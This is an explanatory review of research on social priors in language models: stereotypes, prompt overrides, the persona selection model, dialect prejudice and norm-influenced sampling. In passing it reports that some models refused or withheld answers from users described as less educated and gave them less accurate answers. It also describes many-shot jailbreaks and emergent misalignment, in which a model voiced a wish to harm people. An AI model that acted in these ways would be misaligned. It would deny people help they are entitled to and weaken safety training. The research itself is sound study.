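# Social priors in large language models: the norms they learn in pretraining and how prompts override them

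## What a social prior is and how a prompt can change it

A large language model learns from its training text what people usually do, what they approve of, and what to expect from different kinds of people. These expectations are its social priors, and they shape its answers before a conversation provides any evidence. A user who wants a different answer can change the prompt (the text the model receives), which sometimes has no effect and sometimes reverses the answer.

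Suppose a model is given only the prompt "A customer at a café gets ten dollars too much in change. Does she tell the cashier? Answer yes or no," and its default answer is yes. Adding the line "You are a store detective with thirty years on the job, and you trust nobody" before the question could change the answer to no. Replacing that line with six short stories, about a found umbrella, a double refund and the like, could do the same if each story were followed by a similar question and the answer no. Real experiments make similar comparisons. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) compared prompts that gave no information about a person with prompts that gave the person's demographics or some of the person's other beliefs.

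The two "no" answers may not mean the same thing. After the detective line, the model can give the character's opinion without changing its own estimate of café customers. It might treat the six stories as evidence about people, or only as evidence that "no" is the wanted answer. Much of the difficulty in studying social priors is telling such cases apart.

### Training, prompts and in-context learning

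Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus of books, articles, code and forum threads. A base model is one that has gone through pretraining and nothing else. Given the café question, it carries on whatever document the question seems to come from, perhaps a quiz, perhaps a short story. Instruction tuning is the later training that gets a base model to follow requests. The term usually takes in preference training as well, which rewards the answers that raters like better. Out of this comes the assistant persona, the helpful character in which the model answers by default. (Many papers call everything after pretraining "post-training".)

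A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A role prompt, often placed in the system prompt, tells the model to answer as a given character, profession, status or nationality. Role prompts are common. A Wharton technical report collects vendors' advice on them, including Google's recommendation to "assign a role" and an Anthropic template that reads "You are an expert AI tax analyst." A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, usually an input with its answer, like each of the six stories. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that the prompt causes without changing the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

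*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of demonstrations. Sometimes they only show the model which of its existing skills to apply, as when a few English–French pairs get it to translate. Other times, they give it new information, as when a user's old emails show how that user writes, and the model has to let that information outweigh its own habits. Sorensen and colleagues call the ability to do this in-context steerability. Changing a social prior by example depends mostly on steerability, so good performance on ordinary few-shot tasks is weak evidence that a model can be steered this way.

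### Three kinds of social prior

In the broad sense, a social prior is what a model expects of people and groups, or approves of in them, before the conversation provides evidence about them. "Expects" here refers to the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations.

A descriptive norm is what people usually do, for instance whether most customers mention the extra change or keep quiet. A prescriptive norm is what people think one ought to do. The two can conflict, since many people who would pocket the ten dollars agree that they shouldn't. Other expectations concern the particular person or agent the model is dealing with, such as whether this user is honest or whether the other player in a game will return a favour.

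Researchers can easily measure what a model approves of when they mean to measure what it predicts. For example, "Does she tell the cashier?" is a question about what she does, but a model that developers have tuned to be well behaved may answer whether she should. A researcher who scores its "yes" as a prediction has then recorded approval instead.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) use the term more narrowly, to mean only a model's generalized expectations about its users' intentions. They instilled these expectations by further training models on synthetic documents. As the models' beliefs about users changed, so did their trust in people in general.

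### Shifted, overridden, removed

Suppose the model in the illustration gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 by default. If the six stories lower that to 0.7, the prior has shifted, but the printed answer is still yes, so an experimenter who records only printed answers will report that the stories had no effect. If the probability drops to 0.2, the model is following the context instead of its default, which is an override. The number of stories an override takes depends on how strong the prior was. On one account, prior and evidence add on a log-odds scale.

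A prior that resists a prompt can come from tuning as well as from pretraining. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), a paper on strengthening system prompts, deals with instructions that conflict with the assistant persona, such as refusing harmless questions or simulating low aptitude. It describes the helpful default as a "counter-force" to the prompt in these cases.

Even a prompt that completely overrides a prior cannot remove it, because the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. In a new conversation without the stories, the model answers yes again. Further training changes the weights and could in principle remove a prior, but a change in behaviour after training is weak evidence that it has.

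*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that tuning can weaken a character learned in pretraining without deleting it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, found by having the model write in a given character and then in the opposite one, and subtracting the average activations. The researchers computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite, humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. They then added the early vectors to the activations of the finished, instruction-tuned model. The vectors still pushed its answers towards the traits, though preference training had made the evil and sycophantic ones harder to bring out. Being able to play an evil character is not the same as expecting evil of people, so the experiment bears on social priors only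 by analogy.

### How to measure a prior

The simplest way to measure a social prior is to ask the model directly, either with a survey question about a norm or with a psychological questionnaire on trust. But instruction tuning prepares a model for direct questions, so it may give the approved answer about a group while its other behaviour follows a different pattern. Stated attitudes also don't reliably predict choices. One of the models that Kumar and colleagues trained scored lower on a trust questionnaire than its sister models, yet sent strangers more money than the original model did.

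Indirect association tests try to detect biases that a model's socially acceptable answers may hide. They are modeled on the implicit association tests that psychologists use on people. The model pairs names or groups with words, or divides tasks among characters, and the experimenter looks for a lopsided pattern across many trials. The advantage is that no single item asks for an opinion. But the result depends heavily on the word lists, and a model can pair two words because they often appear together in text. A separate test is needed to show whether such an association affects a decision about a person.

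Economic games measure social priors through choices instead of stated opinions. In the trust game, one player receives a sum, say ten dollars, and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner may return some of it or none. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses this game because sending money means taking a risk based on a belief about the partner. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were close to those of human players. How much the model trusted a partner depended on who the partner was, and a stereotype model based on perceived warmth and competence predicted these differences well.

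However, a model might send eight dollars in a trust game because it predicts a return, because it is generous by default, or because its training text contains many papers about trust games. One check is the dictator game, where the partner can return nothing. Kumar and colleagues ran it and still found some difference in giving between their models, so trust games partly measure something other than trust.

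A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an experimenter with access to these numbers can see whether a "yes" had a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. But the probabilities can also reflect a bias towards one answer in a particular question format. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model worked out in its reasoning that the sum was correct, then began its reply with "No". The paper attributes this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes/no arithmetic questions. An experimenter who asked about café customers in only one wording could easily mistake a similar bias for a view of human nature, so experimenters need to swap the options and rephrase the question.

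Tuning also distorts a model's confidence. Sorensen and colleagues had models predict how individual respondents answered questions in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, from each person's other answers. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B picked the right option 42.1% of the time and the tuned version 40.4%. Yet the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The tuned model was wrong about as often but much more confident. Measuring the strength of a prior from the model's probabilities will therefore give a very different result from counting its answers.

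The last method is to compare a base model with its tuned version to find out which stage of training a prior came from. Sorensen and colleagues did this with tasks that test steerability, where the model has to adapt to a particular person or source. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the damage is fairly specific to steerability. One of their hypotheses is that tuning creates very strong priors that are hard to override with demonstrations. Another is that models are trained too much on tasks with a single right answer.

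Base models are hard to compare with tuned ones because a base model does not really answer questions and usually needs a differently worded prompt. Sorensen and colleagues gave the tuned models three prompt formats and kept the best result, which seems fair. A harder problem is that a base model can carry a disposition that its behaviour does not yet show. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added material about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the difference appeared only after tuning, so a comparison of the two base models alone would have suggested that the added material had almost no effect.

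### The persona selection model

The most explicit account of how pretraining and tuning fit together is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in February 2026. They don't claim the idea is new, and versions of it had circulated since 2022. Pretraining teaches a model many personas, because to predict stories, speeches and forum quarrels it has to learn how different characters talk and act. Post-training then selects one of these personas, the Assistant, and refines it. Even a base model can roughly imitate the Assistant, as Askell and colleagues showed in 2021 by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant in the prompt.

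The formal statement in *the persona selection model* is roughly Bayesian. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over personas, and so with competing hypotheses about the Assistant: it might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training pair, an input x with an output y, then counts as evidence. Write P(h) for the weight of a hypothesis h before the pair. Its weight afterwards is approximately

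P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h),

so characters who would have given the answer y gain weight and the others lose it. What comes out is still a distribution, and the prompt conditions it further. That gives role prompts and demonstrations a common explanation, since both are evidence about who is speaking. It also covers many-shot jailbreaks, prompts with a long run of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Enough such examples outweigh what tuning taught the model about the Assistant.

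On this view, the "yes" in the café example is the Assistant's answer, which may differ from the average opinion in the training text, and the model could already play the store detective before it received the prompt.

Marks and colleagues draw their best evidence from models that generalize oddly from their training. A model trained to insert security holes into code went on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, started answering as if it were the 19th century and said there were 38 US states. Both results make sense if training moves a model toward the sort of character who would write the training text. The broad misalignment does not appear when the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code during training, because writing bad code on request is no sign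 of malice.

All of these explanations came after the results were known. If training on insecure code had not led to wider harm, a defender could have explained that too, by saying that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well. The reply is that the security holes in the training data look too blatant to be careless, and that only the increase in harm over the original model needs explaining. That reply seems right, though it only partly answers the objection. It is also harder to see how the same account could have explained the opposite result for the bird names, but predictions made in advance would still be stronger evidence.

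The behavioural evidence is weaker. Claude models write "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. One of them, when its reply was prefilled with the start of a confession, said its secret goal was to make paperclips, a common motif in stories about AI. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded either response.

Evidence from inside the models is more direct. The vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, long before the model was tuned into an assistant. The vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so only their rough direction was present that early. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple classifiers applied to a model's activations detected emotional content in both base and tuned models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026)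 mapped the activations of models playing 275 roles and found nearly the same main dimensions in the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. However, the base model was processing text that the tuned model had written, which may account for some of the similarity. Lu and colleagues also conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its Assistant region, which is consistent with how easily some role prompts work.

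Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character, that a model always stays in character, or that the Assistant explains everything the system does. They add that interpretability research may overstate the evidence for their theory if features inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones. New features do exist, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

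A coin-flip experiment provides counter-evidence. A prompt written in the user's voice offers two tasks, a pleasant one for heads and a harmful one for tails, and ends just as the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually stayed near even odds across many variants. The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the Assistant was not speaking. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or the model itself may have acquired preferences; the experiment doesn't show which. So a prompt that changes the speaker does not necessarily remove the assistant persona's influence.

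Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, expresses less confidence about how complete its explanation is and whether it will stay accurate as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) objects that the theory does not predict how coherent a persona will be after further training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a rival explanation without characters, in which training on one feature also affects others that lie close to it in the model's internal geometry. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, a model that gives more negative answers about people after such training may be less able to keep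 any character consistent, and its answers would be a poor guide to what it had learned to expect of people.

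## Stereotypes that remain behind neutral answers

A model can reject a stereotype when someone asks about it and still follow it when the task looks harmless. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in GPT-4, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. On a standard set of ambiguous questions about social groups, GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't have enough information 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony", and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. It wrote "white" after every pleasant word and "black" after every unpleasant one.

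So GPT-4 had learned the association, but that alone doesn't show that it would expect anything bad of a Black job applicant.

### The human test

The word list is a version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998. A participant sorts words and faces into categories by pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. In a later round, the pairings switch. The score compares average response times in the two rounds and indicates bias if the participant is slower when Black faces and pleasant words share a key, as it does for many people with egalitarian views.

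Psychologists disagree about what the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures. The traditional view is that it picks up personal attitudes that people can't or won't express. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes growing support for another view, that people automatically learn which things tend to occur together around them and their scores reflect those patterns, whatever they believe. This view suits language models, which learn such patterns in pretraining. IAT scores correlate only weakly with stated attitudes, and the evidence that they predict behaviour is mixed.

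### Word lists and decisions

Bai and colleagues replaced response times with choices. Their prompt contains a shuffled list of words, half from each of two sets, and tells the model to write one of two group words after each. For a test of gender and science, the score is

(share of the words given to "girl" that are humanities) + (share of the words given to "boy" that are sciences) − 1.

A score of 0 means no pattern, 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and −1 means every word goes against it. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score for that reply is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

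The researchers ran 33,600 prompts on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four open models built on Meta's Llama. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes, including nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five grouped as health, which included age and weight. The average bias score was above zero, with a t statistic of 76.39. A sample this large gives a large t even for a modest effect, and dividing by the square root of the number of prompts gives about 0.42 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Bias was strongest for race and weakest for religion. The models showed no bias on names of Asian and Hispanic origin, and they favoured gay people in the sexual orientation test. Larger models tended to show more bias.

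In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two roles between them. For example, it described a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. Across all models, the decisions disadvantaged the marginalized group more often than chance would, but the effect, calculated the same way as before, was only about 0.22 standard deviations, roughly half the size of the word-list effect. The models refused to make about 20% of the decisions but did not refuse any of the word lists.

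Much of this bias depends on the model comparing profiles. When GPT-4 saw one profile and answered yes or no, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for humanities. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training may amplify bias in comparisons because it relies on raters comparing answers.

In GPT-4, each additional point on the word-list score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If it discriminated half the time at a score of 0, it would do so about 73% of the time at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its decisions might have been consistent with its word pairs only because it had just written them. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would run the two tasks in separate conversations and check whether the stereotypes with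 the highest word-list scores also produce the most biased decisions.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from medicine. All ten models tested showed bias on an association test, with an average of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical decisions.

The score has other problems. The model has to pick one of the two groups for every word, so a model that leans slightly towards "white" for each pleasant word can produce the same list as one that leans heavily. The first few pairs may also set a pattern that the model continues. GPT-4's perfect split is therefore weak evidence of a strong prior. The words "black" and "dark" also have negative meanings unrelated to people. Bai and colleagues found the strongest racial bias with the word "black" and less with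 names of African origin, but the result for names is better evidence of bias towards people.

Despite these problems, the gap between direct and indirect answers has appeared again in newer models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but on the word lists most of them paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

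### Counting reasoning tokens

Word lists record only a model's answers. Lee and Lai (2025) wanted a measure closer to the response times in the human test, so in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* they counted the tokens in the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

Each prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, gave a rule such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and asked the model to classify one word, such as "Steve". The other condition reversed the rule. If a model used more tokens under the reversed rule, Lee and Lai took that as a parallel to a person's slower responses. They ran ten such tests with 20 wordings each, for a total of 12,920 calls to each of the three proprietary models. The table shows the number of tests in which each model used significantly more tokens under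 one rule than the other.

| Model | More tokens under the reversed rule | More tokens under the usual rule | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 9 | 0 | 5.89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0 | 1 refusal in all |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10 | 0 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 7 | 21.33% |

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53.33% more tokens on average when the rule reversed the stereotype than when it followed it. Its significant effects ranged from 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.12 to 0.72. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype on every test of race and gender, including about 48 to 67 more on the three tests of men and women.

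The amount of extra reasoning seems to reflect how unfamiliar a pairing is, which is more general than bias. In one of the ten tests, all five models, including Claude, used more tokens when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, and that isn't prejudice in the ordinary sense. "Women and family" is likewise a familiar pairing in English text, whether or not a model expects women to stay at home.

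Another, simpler explanation is that the reversed rule takes more tokens because it is unusual. Under the usual rule, a model could classify "Steve" under "career" from the association alone, without applying the rule. Under the reversed rule, it has to apply the rule, and it may also check whether it has misread an odd instruction. A third condition with an arbitrary pairing, such as men with triangles and women with circles, would help test this explanation. If the arbitrary rule took as many tokens as the reversed one, the difference would come from a shortcut in the usual condition and not from resistance to the reversed rule.

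Dang et al. (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, describe a similar mechanism in ordinary reasoning tasks. They argue that a model quickly guesses an answer from the question, and that this guess leads to redundant reasoning. Removing the question reduced the redundancy, and manually injecting a bias changed how much the model overthought. "Bias" here means a premature guess about any answer, whether or not it has social content.

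Claude's results are harder to explain. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause, but they leave the mechanism open. Claude considered whether the task involved bias in 88.35% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning they could read. It also mentioned the IAT by name 1,672 times. But 1,231 of those mentions came under the reversed rule, where Claude used fewer tokens on the race tests, so recognizing the test doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way.

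The refusals are ambiguous too. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85.02% came under the reversed rule, while 84.43% of Claude's came under the usual one. Lee and Lai conclude that o3-mini suppresses answers that go against stereotypes. But nearly all refusals occurred in the race tests, where either rule makes the model label one racial group "unpleasant". It's possible that o3-mini was more reluctant to say this of White Americans, which would be a troubling asymmetry but a different one. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning, so outsiders can't check. (The company's interface also reported its token counts only in multiples of 64, though Lee and Lai argue that the effects are too large for this to matter much.)

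The experiment does show that a model can use more tokens to reach an answer that overrides a stereotype. In the paper's example, the model follows the reversed rule and classifies "Steve" under "family", but uses 192 tokens instead of 64. Lee and Lai suggest that the extra processing could reduce the quality of reasoning about people who don't fit a stereotype. They did not test this, and doing so would be the most useful next step.

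### Dialect prejudice

All of these experiments name the groups or use words that clearly refer to them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) left race out of the prompt. They adapted the matched-guise method, in which sociolinguists ask people to judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave the models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, and had the models describe the writer of each text.

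The models attributed worse traits and assigned less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. In hypothetical criminal cases, they also convicted these writers and sentenced them to death more often. When the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, the same models chose more positive descriptions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), summarizing these results, notes that the gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training had made the models' open statements about race more positive without removing the prejudice that dialect triggered.

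One explanation is that raters notice an insult to a named group far more easily than a slightly worse job for someone who writes in dialect. Training on their ratings would then correct only what they noticed. Earlier stages of training may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites findings that African American Language accounts for between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training corpora, and that quality filters remove it disproportionately. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during preference training, were about 4% less accurate on average with texts in this variety and often scored the standard version higher. If so, preference training could add to the prejudice as well as fail to correct it.

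The American result may reflect a prior about Black people or one about anyone who writes in a nonstandard way, since a tweet in dialect can also suggest informality, youth or little schooling. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) is relevant because German dialects are not a cue to race in the same way. In its association test, a model links lists of adjectives such as "scholarly" with one of two writers, one of whom uses dialect. If dialect alone brings worse judgements in German, part of the American result may come from a general prejudice against nonstandard language. Both explanations can be true, and the model gives a Black applicant the worse job under either one.

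Researchers often use a single cue, such as a name, to stand for a group, as if any other cue would give the same result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, including Hofmann, found that different cues lead to inconsistent conclusions about bias. They conclude that models respond to linguistic signals and not to stable demographic categories. Prejudice triggered by dialect therefore can't be taken as a model's general view of Black people, and finding no bias with names doesn't rule out prejudice against dialect.

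Experiments on newer models suggest that these stereotypes persist. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gave seven models word-association tests using Straattaal, a variety of Dutch common among young people in multiethnic cities. Qwen3-30B showed little bias, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which were among the larger and newer models tested, showed the most. Bai and colleagues also found more bias in larger models when they tested models from 2023 and 2024.

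One of the Dutch results seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, whose American experiments produced more positive descriptions when race was mentioned openly. In the Dutch tests, naming the language varieties and the ethnic background of the names increased bias, and the scores of the larger models approached the maximum of 1. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Tuning has prepared models for questions that call for an opinion, and a request to describe African Americans sounds like one. A word-sorting task doesn't resemble such a question, so a clear label only makes the association easier to apply. If this is right, tuning changed how the models handle a type of question much more than it changed their associations with the group. This explanation would also fit the stronger bias that Bai and colleagues found for the word "black" than for African names, though the ambiguity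 of "black" could explain that as well.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the same pairs of tweets either separately or side by side, with and without a dialect label. The side-by-side ratings were more biased, which is consistent with the difference between relative and absolute decisions in GPT-4. Having a model rank job applicants may therefore lead to more discrimination than having it score each application separately.

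Some of the newer tests use dialect text written by a language model, a weakness that the original did not have. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to Nigerian varieties of English and to housing decisions, starting from 260 pairs of tweets. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them. The sentences therefore contain the features that a model associates with these varieties, so they may be cruder than real speech and easier for another model to recognize.

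### Users with different biographies

A prior about a group can also affect how well a model serves members of that group. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They placed a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers with those given without one. Some biographies described highly educated native English speakers, and others described people who had little schooling or spoke English as a second language. The user's country also varied between the United States, Iran and China.

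The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results may not hold for the several generations released since. On TruthfulQA, which includes many questions about common misconceptions, all three gave fewer correct answers to less educated users. On science questions, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 also did worse for these users, but GPT-4 did not. Accuracy dropped most for less educated users who were also non-native speakers. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*, Claude 3 Opus also did significantly worse on both tests for highly educated Iranians, while the other two models varied little by country among educated users.

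Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users, sometimes in a patronizing tone. It refused to answer a question about nuclear bombs for a less educated Russian user but answered it correctly for a highly educated one, so the refusal was due to the user's biography rather than a lack of knowledge. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, suggests that alignment training may encourage models to withhold information from some users to avoid misinforming them. Another possible explanation is a separate prior that the user means harm.

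The wrong answers need a different explanation from the refusals. A model might infer from the biography what kind of text it is in, and predict the answer that such a person would give or expect. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed sharper declines for less educated users on questions designed to trigger misconceptions, which fits this explanation. Preference training could have the same effect if it rewards answers that agree with what the user probably believes. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. It also uses biographies that state each trait outright, while real users mostly reveal their background through how they write. Given what Tonneau and colleagues found about cues, the size of the effect could be quite different for real users.

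### Instructions and reasoning against bias

*Lost in Translation* (2026) tested a very simple remedy on ten models by adding a sentence before each item that said common stereotypes about social groups are false. This changed the scores by less than 0.003, as did an irrelevant neutral sentence. A sentence saying that stereotypes are true raised the English score in all ten models, but only by 0.013 on average. For comparison, the models' English scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.552.

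This test measured the probability the models assigned to different continuations, and the paper concludes that such a preamble has little effect on tuned models in that setting. A general claim about stereotypes is also a weak intervention because it includes neither instructions nor demonstrations of fair answers. The rules in Lee and Lai's experiment were much more specific, and a model can follow such a rule even when the rule reverses the stereotype. But a rule that fixes the answer for every group is useless to someone who wants an unbiased judgement.

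In the Dutch experiment, bias was lowest when the instructions placed the model inside the group that speaks the variety, higher when they assigned no group, and highest when they placed it outside. All of these differences were significant. These instructions assign the model a role more than they correct it, and they might work by changing whose associations it reproduces.

Another method is to have the model criticize its own answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) used a follow-up prompt to do this after a word-association test, and ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its pairs. When Bai and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-4 to moderate its own responses, it mostly failed to detect the bias. The wording may explain the difference, since a question that suggests a mistake encourages the model to find one. To show that the method detects bias, researchers would also need to test whether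 the model reports bias in lists with no stereotyped pattern. Even if the method works, the criticism comes only after the model has given the biased answer.

Bias fell most when models could reason before answering. Apsel and Jones ran the word-list test 50 times in each condition for each of the fifteen stereotypes that had shown consistent bias.

| Models compared | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
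|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The comparison for Claude is the cleanest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model. Its score was 69% lower with reasoning on. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so their training could account for some of the gap between them. Gemini's score hardly changed with the same kind of switch, so reasoning alone is not enough to lower the score. Instructing Llama to think step by step had no effect. Jia and colleagues likewise found that chain-of-thought reasoning did not significantly reduce bias in their ten models.

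Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. "Restore" and "cause" are both fairly neutral, but "restore" tends to appear near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones. The models showed this association too, and reasoning did not reduce it, which suggests that reasoning does not weaken learned associations in general. More likely, it lets some models apply what they learned about social groups in tuning, either while they choose the words or by suppressing a biased answer before they give it.

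It is hard to tell from these results whether the indirect measure changes with the direct one, because in many of these models the direct measure is already near zero and has little room to fall. Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback improved direct answers about race but left the dialect prejudice in place, so at least that kind of training can change the direct measure without changing the indirect one. Reasoning brought the indirect scores of Claude and the OpenAI models closer to their direct answers, but possibly by helping them recognize the test. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that such models could give better answers on this task and still be biased elsewhere. Running the dialect experiment with and without reasoning would be a harder test, since nothing in the prompt mentions race.

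## What models think people do, and what they think people should do

Stereotypes are priors about particular groups, but models also learn norms for people in general. When asked what people do, a model can answer partly with what people ought to do. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this, and claims that when a model picks one example from many possible ones, it favours options that are common but also ones that are good. Its picks therefore tend to fall between the average and an ideal, even if it isn't prompted for either.

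The idea comes from psychology. In 2020, Bear and colleagues asked people how many hours of television someone watches in a day on average, how many would be ideal, and what number first came to mind. The mean answers were 3.38, 1.63 and 2.87. Sivaprasad and colleagues turn such answers into a score. If A is the reported average, I the ideal and S the sample, then

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I),

where the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α means that the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between A and I makes different quantities comparable. For television this gives 0.51/1.75, or about 0.29, so the number that came to mind was 29% of the way from the average to the ideal.

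### An invented hobby

Experimenters don't know what average and what ideal a model has learned for a familiar activity, so Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby, "glubbing", and supplied both in the prompt. They gave GPT-4 a hundred values for glubbing hours, each with a grade from A+ to D−, as in "43:C, 35:C-, 63:B+". The values came from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. The best grades went to high values in one version, low values in another, and values near the mean in a control version. The prompt ended with "Based on this, pick a sample number of glubbing hours." The researchers ran each version a hundred times and also had the model report the average, to check that it had understood the list.

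| Numbers with the best grades | Average the model reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 reported the average correctly every time, but its samples moved towards whichever numbers had good grades. Lists with two peaks gave the same pattern (sample means of 47.43 and 41.26). When the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random, the samples did not shift significantly. Results were similar for other invented activities, other ways of asking for a sample, and most of the other models tested.

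The theory predicts the direction of the shift but not its size, which is much less regular. A low ideal moved the samples by 8.5 hours and a high one by only 1.8. When the researchers raised the mean of the list to 445, the imbalance reversed, and the high ideal moved the samples up by 44 while the low one moved them down by 3.

Bear and colleagues had run almost the same experiment on 1,200 people, with a hobby called "flubbing", and had found a formula that fitted the human answers well:

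P(x) ∝ f(x) · exp(v(x)).

Here f(x) is how often the number x occurs and v(x) is how good it is. An excellent but rare number can therefore score lower than a fairly good, common one. On a log scale the two terms add. GPT-4's means moved in the same directions as the human means, which is weaker evidence than showing that the formula also fits GPT-4.

No model could have learned about glubbing in pretraining, so both the average and the ideal came from the context. GPT-4 already had a tendency to let the ideal affect its choice. This could be a deep feature of how models sample, as Sivaprasad and colleagues think, or a reasonable guess about what the request meant. A person who saw a hundred graded numbers and then read "pick a sample" might well suppose that the grades mattered. When prompts told the model not to favour higher numbers (or lower ones, where those had the better grades), the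 samples still moved towards the ideal. That counts against the idea that the model was guessing what the request meant, though such an instruction also draws attention to the grades.

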